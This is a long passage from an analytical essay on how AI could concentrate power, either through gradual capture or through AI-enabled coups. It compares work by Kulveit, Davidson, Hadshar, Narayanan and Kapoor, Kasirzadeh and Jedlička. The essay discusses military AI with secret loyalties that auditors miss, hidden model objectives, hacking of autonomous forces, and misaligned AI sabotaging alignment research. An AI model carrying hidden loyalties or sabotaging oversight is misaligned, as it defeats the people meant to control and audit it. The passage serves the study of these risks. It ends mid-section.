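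At the start, citizens can make a powerful threat. A general strike that stopped half of household taxes would cost the government 40% of its revenue, and many of the strikers would be the clerks and police officers it relied on to end the strike. The AI firms can threaten to leave, but the government would lose only 2.5% of its revenue, which it could absorb. The government can also fine the firms, break them up or ban their products.

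By year 8, a strike would still hurt more than the firms' departure, but it is harder to organise because millions of people have to stop work together, while only a few boards have to decide to move a business abroad. A loss of 15% would force the government into an emergency budget, so ministers now consult the firms before regulating them. Ministers could still refuse the firms' demands, because enough officials remember how to run the tax office without AI.

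In year 15, the government could borrow enough to get through a strike, and the workers who might strike no longer staff the ministries. The firms could take away 30% of its revenue and switch off the systems that collect taxes and pay pensions. The government's one remaining serious threat is to seize the firms' data centres, which are much harder to move abroad than profits. To carry out that threat, it would need engineers who could run the data centres and a police force that didn't depend on the same firms.

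If the shares change steadily between the dates in the table, the firms' threat becomes more costly than the citizens' in about year 11, a year with no election or new law.

Whether people would notice depends partly on growth. If the republic's revenue grew by about 8% a year, it would more than triple in fifteen years. Households could then be no poorer and pay as much tax as at the start, even though their share of revenue had fallen from 80% to 25%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but lose influence over what happens. At 2% growth, household taxes would have to fall by more than half. Wages might have collapsed, which people would certainly notice, or the government might have used the AI revenue to cut taxes, which they would probably welcome. Rentier states have often done the latter, and Kulveit and colleagues note that people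 who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics.

The example also assumes that the AI firms act together. If ten equal firms supplied the 60% and one left, the government would lose at most 6%, and the other nine would compete for the departing firm's customers. Drago and Laine expect a few players to control AI because developing it takes immense capital, and the firms' power in the example depends on their being right. It is also unclear whether the government or the firms would dominate, though citizens lose influence either way. In many oil states the rulers control the oil, so independence from taxpayers makes them stronger, but in the republic private firms control the AI.

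### Dependence on AI advisers

People could still vote to stop this if they understood what was happening, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may weaken that understanding too. People turn to AI for news, advice and company because it is patient, cheap and always available. As more public life passes through AI, anyone who avoids it is at a greater disadvantage, much as people who avoid lawyers struggle to deal with the courts.

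Politicians have the same reasons to use AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, they ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and eventually what the existing law is. The law may become so complicated that people can't deal with it unaided, and anyone reviewing an AI system's decision may need another AI system. In the invented republic, a member of parliament who wonders whether a bill favours the AI company might ask the company's own AI, which also drafted the bill. The answer could be honest, but the member has no independent way to check it.

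*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) treats government as a loop in which institutions take in information from the public, process it and respond. The dangers it lists include a congested bureaucracy, authority that nobody can audit, and the concentration of authority in the companies that provide the models. A company could gain this kind of influence just by supplying the system that officials consult first, without lying to anyone.

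Hadshar similarly worries that society may lose the ability to understand what is going on, partly because technology is changing so quickly. This is her main reason for doubting that society will prevent extreme concentrations of power just because hardly anyone wants them. Her worry applies at least as much to rapid progress as to slow progress. Dependence on advisers, however, takes time to develop, because people need years of good advice before they stop checking it.

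### Why slow change helps

Several of these effects take time to build up. An agency that stops recruiting and loses 7% of its remaining staff each year will have lost about two-thirds of them after fifteen years without dismissing anyone. By then, few people inside it can do the work unaided, so going back would mean training a new workforce. Expectations speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace, and the resulting skill shortage makes AI more necessary. Political influence builds up in a similar way, as companies use their profits to obtain favourable rules and those rules increase their profits.

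Gradual change also gives opponents no obvious moment to act. During a coup, soldiers and officials know they have to choose a side, whereas in a gradual capture they face a series of ordinary decisions, most of which have real benefits. When the republic's welfare agency buys an AI system, people get their payments sooner, and anyone who objects has to defend the old delays. Even a determined opponent might not know at what point to resist. Kulveit and colleagues list as open research questions how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and when the loss of influence becomes critical.

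Slow progress also helps rivals keep up, and it makes a lead of a few months hardly enough to overpower a state. Because nobody can take over, companies and countries go on competing, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account competition drives AI adoption. A company that insists on careful human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its ministries and armed forces fears falling behind one that replaces them with AI.

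But competition also protects against capture by a small group. A government with three equally good suppliers can dismiss one. For a few people to gain control, something has to remove that choice. The suppliers might merge, unite against regulation, or make their systems so hard to replace that each ministry is stuck with the one it has. Slow spread therefore explains why institutions would come to depend on AI, but a small group gains control only if ownership is also concentrated.

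### Whether institutions would adapt

The same slowness could also prevent capture, because it gives institutions time to respond. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because it takes time for researchers to invent better methods, for companies to turn them into products, and for people and organisations to learn to use those products. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity noticeably raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

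Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make organisations cautious and give regulators a reason to step in. The driverless-car company Cruise, for instance, lost its licence and then fell behind Waymo, which had a stronger safety record.

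They also reject the first step in the argument for capture, that institutions will stop needing people. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect people to spend more of their time directing, monitoring and correcting it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. People who do this work could still refuse to cooperate. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI's benefits and harms come from its use, not its development, which gives governments, companies and individuals "many points of leverage".

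Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power with inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the dangers that matter most if AI is a normal technology. They expect these dangers, which come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, to be extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They propose making society more resilient through competition, openly available models and several independent regulators. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would also concentrate power. However, their essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't discuss the soldiers and police officers whose refusal to obey has often restrained governments.

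*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared three months before their essay, so it isn't a direct reply, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the danger and stop it. They doubt that institutions could protect one another, because each would be under the same pressure. For example, voters might ask the government to defend their incomes while AI companies used their growing wealth to influence both the government and the voters.

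Even a successful defence could shift the problem from the economy to politics. Taxing AI firms to give everyone an income would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable the AI, the more reason companies have to evade the limits, and countries that accept them may fall behind those that don't.

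Drago and Laine are more hopeful about reform but doubt that it can succeed without technology that keeps people economically useful. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they warn that the incentives could change while governments are still working on new laws and institutions. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies.

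Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest where adaptation is likely to fail. They explain that safety regulation works well in transport because people can usually see which product caused an accident, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm it has done, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of influence over a tax office looks much more like the social media case, since there would be no accident to investigate. They also warn that if governments adopt AI too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability, so caution could also contribute to capture.

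Much depends on whether keeping people in charge is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will do so because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Kulveit and colleagues think careful oversight will become too expensive to survive competition. The answer may differ between kinds of work and change as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice, but they believe few real-world tasks resemble chess.

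The Industrial Revolution also brought exploitation and inequality, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that socialism arose in response. Societies adapted over several generations, and workers could force many of the changes because factories couldn't run without them. The people who supervise AI will still have that kind of power if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, most people will have lost it, and extra time to adapt will help them much less than it helped factory workers.

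## Which routes in the AI-enabled coups report need a fast jump

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the main account on the seizure side of the debate. It explains how a small group, or even one person, might take over a country, partly because a fast jump in capability could give a few people a large advantage, and partly because slow adoption could leave institutions unable to do without AI. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Davidson that year, the host introduced him as a researcher of "abrupt seizures of power", but a seizure can be abrupt even if the technology behind it took twenty years to develop and install. Some of the report's routes to a coup need fast AI progress. Others would work without it, and one might work better without it.

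### What the authors assume

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. The fields also include physical work, so this AI could control robots that replace soldiers. Assuming that it needs no more computation than a human brain, they estimate that the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000.

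All of this describes a level of ability, not how quickly AI reaches it. That could take four months of explosive progress or fifteen years of steady improvement. Davidson and colleagues cite researchers and industry leaders who thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, but those forecasts are about when such AI will arrive and leave open how quickly AI will improve around that time.

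The AI-enabled coups report identifies three risk factors. *Singular loyalty* means an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group, where human staff might have refused. *Secret loyalty* means AI appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. *Exclusive access* means a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at the tasks a coup requires. Singular and secret loyalty become dangerous once governments and armies use the AI, whereas exclusive access can be dangerous before they do.

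Davidson and colleagues derive two broad types of coup from these risk factors. One uses military AI. The other includes conventional coups and *backsliding*, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their power.

The report also lists three matters on which its analysis needs no strong assumptions: the number of leading AI projects, the country's political system, and whether developers can align AI, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend. The speed of AI progress isn't on the list, so the report doesn't claim there that speed is irrelevant.

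Elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion might make all the abilities useful for a coup appear at around the same time. They add that the first project to automate AI research might quickly pull far ahead of its competitors, and that rapid progress could let somebody build a military force in secret. A footnote cites Davidson's then-unpublished estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates.

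If that happened, a four-month lead would equal roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. At the normal pace, by the formula used earlier, it would make the leader only about 1.8 times as efficient as its rival. Davidson and his co-authors are open about the role fast progress plays in their argument. But Davidson himself estimated that a jump of that size was somewhat less likely than not, and the report doesn't sort its routes by whether they need one.

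### The routes compared

A route can need a large capability gap without needing a fast jump. Such a gap exists when one group's AI is far better than the AI of anyone who might stop it. A fast jump can open one, but a government could also do so by moving all advanced AI development into a single project or by restricting who may use the best systems.

| Route | Does it need a large capability gap? | Does it need wide deployment? | Does it need a fast jump? |
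|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure: military AI openly obeys one person | No | Yes, in the armed forces | No |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Not strictly, but a gap makes them much harder to detect | Yes, in the armed forces | No, but a jump helps |
| Hacking of military AI | Yes, in cyber capabilities | Yes, in the armed forces | Only if nothing else opens the gap |
| Rapid, secret build-up of military force | Yes, in weapons research and production | No | Yes, in nearly every version |
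| Conventional coups and backsliding | No, though exclusive access would help | Not in the armed forces, but some in government or the economy | No |

Deployment might be "wide" enough to be dangerous even if the army is only partly automated, because a small force can carry out a coup when the rest of the army stays out of it. Davidson and colleagues point out that 150 soldiers once overthrew the president of Gabon, and that 60 did the same in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Ten were enough for the 1981 coup in Ghana.

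### Armies loyal to one leader

A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and can argue that military AI should obey orders as soldiers do. The AI's designers might train it to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which comes first. Davidson and colleagues note that existing military AI leaves legal judgements to human operators. A fully autonomous weapon has no operator who could refuse an order, and people may be reluctant to let it decide that a commander is breaking the law.

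None of this requires one AI developer to be ahead of another. Hadshar made this point in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, after the interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that fears about concentrated power depend on a fast-moving world. Hadshar agreed about one scenario, in which a company quickly and secretly builds a robot army, and said a big intelligence explosion is "entirely load bearing" there. But she didn't think a head of state who deploys personally loyal military AI would need one. Several equally capable companies could be competing to sell the government its systems. The takeover would be possible because the government's own checks had decayed and the companies had failed to agree not to help.

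Competition between suppliers can protect a government from any one of them, but in Hadshar's example the danger comes from the customer. A company that refused to supply loyal systems might lose the contract to one that agreed.

Davidson had given Filan a similar answer. In his example, the American military adopts AI quickly because of tension with China, while the president insists on the usual chain of command. The president doesn't need a superhuman adviser to see the value of an obedient army. Davidson thought loyal AI throughout the government and armed forces could be enough for a coup by itself. He found it "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access could be enough without loyal AI in those institutions.

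Speed still matters to this route because it can push armies to adopt new technology hastily. Davidson and colleagues expect millions of AI researchers to advance military technology so quickly that armies feel forced to deploy it before it is safe. Slower progress would relieve some of that pressure, although war or the fear of war could also create it.

Qureshi objected that armies usually adopt technology slowly, because established suppliers resist replacement and procurement takes years. This made Hadshar more worried, because an army that has put off AI for years has little practice in checking it and may then suddenly rush to adopt it. She would be more comfortable with a medium pace throughout. She thinks it matters most how carefully an army deploys AI, though she accepts that haste makes care harder.

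A fast jump might hinder this route. If AI went from human-level to far beyond it in a few months, an army would still have mostly its existing weapons, whose human crews could refuse an illegal order. Ten years of steady progress would leave time to replace those crews with AI, but it would also give a legislature time to require that military AI obey the law and that several officers share control of it. Whether slow progress makes such a coup more likely therefore depends a great deal on whether anyone with the power to impose safeguards wants them.

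An autocracy may have few such people. Davidson told Filan that countries such as China and Russia were "in the fullness of time" at very large risk, because their leaders already hold much of the power they would need. He thought refusing to sell AI to such governments would only delay the problem, since China would eventually develop powerful AI of its own and sell it to other autocracies. His forecast requires only that the technology eventually reach these countries, with no need for a lead or a sudden jump.

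### Secret loyalties and hacking

Davidson and colleagues think secret loyalties would most probably serve an executive at a leading AI project, who would have to hide them from everyone else. Auditors could miss the loyalties because their own AI is much weaker than the company's, which a fast jump would make more likely. They could also miss them because the company doesn't let auditors see enough, which depends on laws and contracts and can happen at any pace of progress. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams that could examine its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

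Slow progress is bad for this kind of conspirator because the deception has to last. Davidson told Filan that somebody might invent a better test five years later and try it on a stored copy of the model. He suspected that a company considering the idea might find the risk of exposure too high for most of an intelligence explosion, until its AI became good enough to solve the problem. If that is right, the route becomes practical only late in a takeoff. In a slow takeoff, the plotters might have to wait years while auditing tools improved and rules tightened.

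They would face a further obstacle inside the armed forces. Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of different AI systems for different equipment, rather than copies of a single model, with contractors and security staff reviewing the designs. He thinks it might be impossible to make all of that answer to one company. A head of state avoids both difficulties by publicly claiming a right to the army's obedience.

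A second AI developer would make secret loyalties much less useful. Davidson told Filan that two separate laboratories could provide much of the available protection against coups. Each could inspect the other's models, and an army could let one company's system shut down a machine controlled by the other's. But this works only while the two are close in ability. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even with plenty of time and the best intentions, an army would struggle to check a supplier with a massive advantage, because only that supplier's AI would be powerful enough to do the checking. A fast jump therefore helps conspirators mainly by removing this safeguard.

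A coup by hacking requires both an army that already depends on autonomous systems and a group whose cyber capabilities far exceed the defenders'. Davidson and colleagues note that armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that too few of their systems are autonomous for hacking to make a coup possible.

In the report's hacking scenario, government policy creates the gap. A state centralises AI development on national security grounds and reserves the most advanced cyber capabilities for the president and a few senior officials. Such a gap could last as long as the policy did. Davidson and colleagues think centralisation could give one project a lead of many years, and a five-year lead at the normal pace gives the same efficiency advantage as a six-month lead at ten times that pace. Foreign rivals might be much closer behind, but a domestic coup requires an advantage only over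 others in the country.

Slower progress would still help the defenders. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving powerful cyber tools first to the people who protect AI projects, armed forces and essential infrastructure, then sharing them more widely. That takes time, and after a sudden jump, people with exclusive access might be able to act before the defenders had finished.

### A secret army

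The secret build-up is the only military route that doesn't require the state's army to have adopted AI. Instead, somebody has to build a rival force so quickly, and with so few people, that nobody intervenes. Davidson and colleagues observe that building a significant military force has always been slow and visible. They think this could change because one project's AI might do more intellectual work on military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

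A large gap without fast progress wouldn't be enough. A project five years ahead of everyone else but progressing at the normal rate would need years to design and produce its weapons, and suppliers, neighbours or tax inspectors would have many chances to notice. So Hadshar is right to treat the explosion as essential here, though not for hacking, which needs only the gap.

The route also needs industry to speed up. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they say robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. A short burst of software progress might end before much of the hardware existed. Davidson told Filan that a coup of this kind relies on "the more sci-fi-esque claims" about what superintelligent AI could do with little physical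 infrastructure.

In a version that needs less secrecy, a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI might openly come to dominate industry, and turn its factories to military use only when the government tried to restrain it. Davidson and colleagues argue that the government might react too late, because complex antitrust cases often take many years and American law permits a monopoly that hasn't behaved anti-competitively. The company would still have to keep its near-monopoly while it built the factories, which would be very difficult if competitors were only a few months behind.

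Davidson and colleagues mention, but don't analyse, a peaceful variant that wouldn't be a coup, in which a company grows so much faster than the rest of the country that it can legally buy control of most resources. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that one company or country growing enough to dominate the world economy also depends on quite a big intelligence explosion.

### Backsliding

Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though very few in mature democracies. They cite Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples of backsliding, which has done more damage to established democracies than coups in recent decades.

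When backsliding goes far enough, political scientists may call the result an executive coup. Davidson described this to Filan as "less discrete" than a military coup. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to say exactly when that changed. Its leaders filled the courts and the legislature with supporters and rewrote laws to concentrate power in the presidency. Most of that process is capture because it happens in many small steps, so the best-known account of AI-enabled seizure also includes a route to capture.

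AI could make backsliding easier even if no developer has a lead. Job losses and disputes over new technology might cause the kind of turmoil that weakens democracies. A government that gets its revenue from AI firms would depend less on its citizens, an argument that Davidson and colleagues take from Drago's early writing on the intelligence curse. Governments also have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them, for instance by enforcing minor laws strictly against opponents. Replacing officials with loyal AI would be especially harmful in an electoral commission or another body meant to restrain the leader.

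These effects depend much more on governments and businesses adopting AI than on a rapid jump in its capabilities. Most of them could develop over ten or twenty years.

Exclusive access to very capable AI would help a backsliding leader plan political strategy and control what people hear, but the abilities needed for these might not arrive together. Davidson told Filan that AI persuasion had progressed surprisingly far, and recalled studies in which AI was close to the most persuasive people. He expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because developers can check a proof automatically but can't easily check whether a political plan would have worked. After a fast jump, the interval between persuasive AI and strategic AI might be too short to matter. In a slow takeoff, a leader could have persuasive AI and obedient AI officials for years before having a superhuman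 strategist. The leaders of Venezuela and Hungary weakened democracy without any of these.

Even a small difference in quality between AI systems could give one product the influence of a monopoly, without any explosion in capability. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army that has not automated its forces buys AI advice from several companies. Most officers use the best product, so whoever controls it can influence what nearly the whole army believes.

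### What remains without the jump

Without a fast jump, the greatest danger shifts from the heads of AI companies to heads of state. The secret build-up and secret loyalties best suit the head of an AI company, and slow progress weakens those routes most. Openly loyal armies and backsliding favour a head of state, who already commands soldiers and officials, and slow progress weakens these routes little or not at all. Davidson told Filan that a company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, while a president would have to intervene substantially in its development to get the same access. In a slow takeoff, this access gives the company less of an advantage because its competitors soon have something similar, but the president's legal authority over the army is as useful as before.

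It is hard to say how much of the total risk would disappear if progress were slow. Davidson gave Filan a rough figure of 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, which he called "very made up", but did not say how slower progress would change it. He thought it likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would try to increase their own influence. He was less sure that anyone would take an egregious step, or that the attempt would work, and suggested odds of about 40% for each of these. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company and a president are separate threats.

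Even Hadshar's slow scenarios may assume some acceleration. She distinguished an intelligence explosion from change that is merely faster than today's. If the world kept to its present pace, she said, she would expect institutions to respond in time, though she didn't find that future very plausible. That expectation seems too broad for the head-of-state route. Venezuela's courts and legislature had years to respond to a leader who was taking them over, and he succeeded anyway. Her expectation fits better where institutions are still independent and only need time to write new rules.

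The pace of progress also affects which safeguards are worth having. Hadshar and MacAskill favour an international project that would pay several private companies to develop AI. Their model is Intelsat, which managed a global satellite network. Hadshar acknowledged that this depends on there being no massive intelligence explosion, because one company might then leave the rest behind. Slow progress keeps the companies close enough in capability to check one another, but they would be little help against a president to whom all their systems were loyal. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and a country with an automated army would need that rule however slowly the technology had arrived.

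## Whether the accounts of gradual capture need slow progress

Several routes in the coups report would work in a slow takeoff. Accounts of gradual capture, by contrast, might fail if AI improves too quickly. But "gradual" can describe how people lose power, how AI improves or how AI spreads, and people could lose power gradually even if AI improved in leaps.

### What "gradual" commits an author to

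Someone who writes about a gradual loss of power might mean that it can happen without a jump in AI's abilities, that it can happen only without one, or that it is a more likely danger than a sudden takeover. These claims are easy to confuse, but showing that the first is true doesn't show that the others are. An account depends on there being no jump only if it includes the claim that a jump would stop the gradual process.

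Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance" in what AI can do, through many smaller shifts in how society works. Their introduction describes AI advancing "without necessarily any acute jumps in capabilities". The words "even" and "necessarily" allow for a jump, and Kulveit and colleagues never argue that one would protect people.

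Faster progress would make some of the mechanisms of gradual capture worse. Over the past few decades, people have slowly become warier of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could invent and test new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. They also think AI may outpace regulators. A company that employs a person has to pay at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, but it faces few such costs when it uses AI. Until the rules catch up, companies have another reason to replace people with AI.

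Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of gradual capture substantial but don't rank it against a sudden takeover. In their survey of related work, they quote a much bolder forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch, without endorsing it. In 2024, Critch put the chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI, and die out as a result, at 50%. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

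*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the gradual disempowerment paper, disputes how likely this outcome is. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income that used to go to workers will go to the owners of capital, who are still people. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to agree on a way to stop it. The notes therefore rate the disempowerment of everybody, in a world that has solved alignment, as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

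That estimate applies to a future in which no human group ends up in charge. The argument is much more convincing, according to the same notes, if it ends with most people powerless and a small elite in control, without anyone having set out to seize power. That outcome is capture, so the low estimate is little reason to think capture unlikely. The notes still rank coups as the greater concern because coups would concentrate power further.

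### A slow build-up with a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024, revised 2025) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the *decisive hypothesis*, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. On the *accumulative hypothesis*, AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, security breaches and job losses, which spread between the economy, politics and the armed forces and make one another worse. Each disruption leaves society less able to recover from the next. Eventually society reaches a threshold at which even a modest shock can make it collapse.

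Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised. Protests and riots follow, years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

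This triggering event adds a sudden moment to a gradual account, but it doesn't require a jump in AI's abilities. Kasirzadeh cites catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that explains how steady changes in a system can produce an abrupt shift. On the accumulative hypothesis, society collapses suddenly because it has become fragile, and the AI behind the final shock need be no more capable than the previous year's. Nobody has to seize control for this collapse to happen, though a crisis on that scale might give somebody the chance to take emergency powers.

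The 2040 example is a poor test of the hypothesis because its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. That makes it hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. A local blackout or the failure of one bank would have been a better trigger. Kasirzadeh also lists the early warning signs of a threshold as an open research question, so for now nobody could tell how close a society was to collapse.

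Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't need a trigger, because in the relative disempowerment they describe, people can lose their influence without any crisis. Later work has blurred this difference. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines her accumulative hypothesis, with a critical event that sets off the catastrophe. But the pathway it describes comes from a gradual disempowerment scenario in which capable AI leads to widespread use, AI displaces workers, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. None of these steps is a triggering event, so a government that relied on the definition might wait for a crisis that never came.

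### The social singularity

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticised both accounts for neglecting the social mechanisms that would help determine whether gradual change ends in catastrophe. Jedlička uses "social mechanism" to mean a recurring process through which people and institutions shape how a technology spreads and what it does.

He begins by saying that the gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. He attributes this assumption to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. As one sign of this, he quotes Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives".

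He then argues that both accounts include only feedback that reinforces each change, and none that counteracts it. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response changes what happens next. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. People who believe that AI will take their jobs can organise before it does, and Jedlička points to the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023. He can imagine such disputes growing into a conflict between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people it has displaced.

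Jedlička also objects that gradual scenarios show AI spreading in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese government keeps tight control over deployment, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. He expects these differences to produce different outcomes. He concludes that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less plausible than a future that could take many paths, some leading to a backlash, new restrictions or open conflict.

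One possibility is what he calls a *social singularity*. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as an intelligence explosion, beyond which everything changes. A social singularity is a sudden break in the life of a society caused by people's expectation of that threshold. They might act as though it had already arrived, and so halt or redirect the technology that alarmed them. AI could therefore cause an abrupt political crisis while still improving slowly.

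The criticism is strongest where it concerns uninterrupted progress. In an earlier talk, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, Jedlička (2025) argued that models of accelerating progress underestimate the chance of a slowdown, a standstill or even a reversal. That chance gets little attention in either account of gradual capture.

His complaint about feedback goes too far. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. She also allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length how states, markets and culture restrain one another, and argue that AI would weaken those restraints. They also suggest that competition could defeat resistance. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but that economic and military rivalry limits where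 a society can end up. Jedlička cites the same work for its account of technological determinism but treats rivalry mainly as a source of conflict.

Past revolts against machinery support only part of Jedlička's case, because they are good evidence that people will resist AI but poor evidence that they will stop it. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

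Kulveit and colleagues partly answer him in their earlier discussion of AI-equipped police and armies, which might predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly. Both could be right at different times. A revolt has a much better chance while soldiers and police officers are still human, so it matters whether people become alarmed before or after those jobs disappear. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that, for a period, machines may still struggle with physical work while human labour becomes more valuable. People could use the extra leverage this gives them to strengthen their institutions. A social singularity would help most during that period, which slow progress would probably lengthen.

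Uneven adoption of AI is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be worldwide and permanent. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a single country could be captured, because that country's citizens gain little from a neighboring country's freedom. The differences in adoption also might not last if countries that limit AI fall behind, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Jedlička allows that the world might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a revolution interrupted it, and that takeover attempts remain possible. His criticism gives good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but it doesn't show that a gradual loss of power is impossible. Conflict might even speed up the loss, since, as he notes, governments sometimes emerge stronger after suppressing a revolt. In the invented republic, a failed uprising in year ten could persuade ministers to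 buy the automated police force they had been hesitating over.

### If a fast jump interrupts

A jump in AI's abilities could also interrupt a gradual capture. Suppose a jump comes in year six in the republic, when AI firms supply just under a quarter of the government's revenue. The ministries have handed over much of their routine casework by then, but experienced officials still remember how to do it.

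The jump might cut the process short, because a few executives with exclusive access to the new systems could take control directly. The other nine years of the capture would then never happen. Kulveit and colleagues would still be right that people can lose power without a jump, but the process they describe would not have ended the republic's democracy.

A jump in AI capabilities might also rescue people from gradual capture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most distinctive form of the danger requires AI that stays slightly misaligned for years, neither hostile to people nor reliable in serving them. During those years, developers could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a person. Those systems would make steady progress if they were cooperative enough, but hostile ones might sabotage the work,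 and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover.

This argument assumes that AI becomes superhuman well before society has finished handing over control to it. If superhuman AI were still twenty years away, the slight misalignment could last for most of that time. The argument also doesn't apply to capture by a small group, which doesn't require misaligned AI. A company, for example, could capture power using its own AI that served it faithfully.

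Alternatively, six years of gradual change might have made a seizure easier. The republic's payments, tax records and official correspondence would already run on systems the plotters understood, and they would need fewer human accomplices than at the start. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she worries most about several dangers combining in this way, including power grabs, concentrated wealth and a public that can't tell what is going on. Historians might blame the coup alone, although the same coup could have failed six years earlier.

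The whole process might also take only a few years. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares the phrase "gradual disempowerment" to "slow takeoff", since both describe changes that could happen that quickly and are gradual only relative to the standard scenario. Critch also forecasts that much of the handover will happen within a decade.

A capture that took three years instead of fifteen would almost certainly require mass dismissals. At the 7% a year assumed earlier, an agency that stops recruiting would lose only a fifth of its staff in three years. To lose two-thirds, it would have to shrink by about 30% a year. People would notice the dismissals, and many of the officials could return if the government changed its mind. But parliament would have only three years to act, and ministers might sign long contracts with AI suppliers before anyone had studied the consequences.

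Control over information would be especially hard to build up so quickly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that epistemic influence, which affects people's ability to understand the world, may matter more if AI progress is slower, because fast progress leaves too little time for anyone to gain much power through epistemic feedback loops. In such a loop, a company whose AI filters the news shifts public opinion, which changes an election or a law, and the result brings the company more users or money to influence the next one. A country that votes every four years would hold at most one election in three years, but three or four in fifteen.

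Hadshar also thinks that rapid change makes it harder for people to understand events. That confusion could help a group that is already powerful enough to act, even if change is too fast for anyone to build up power by confusing people.

### What gradual accounts assume about speed

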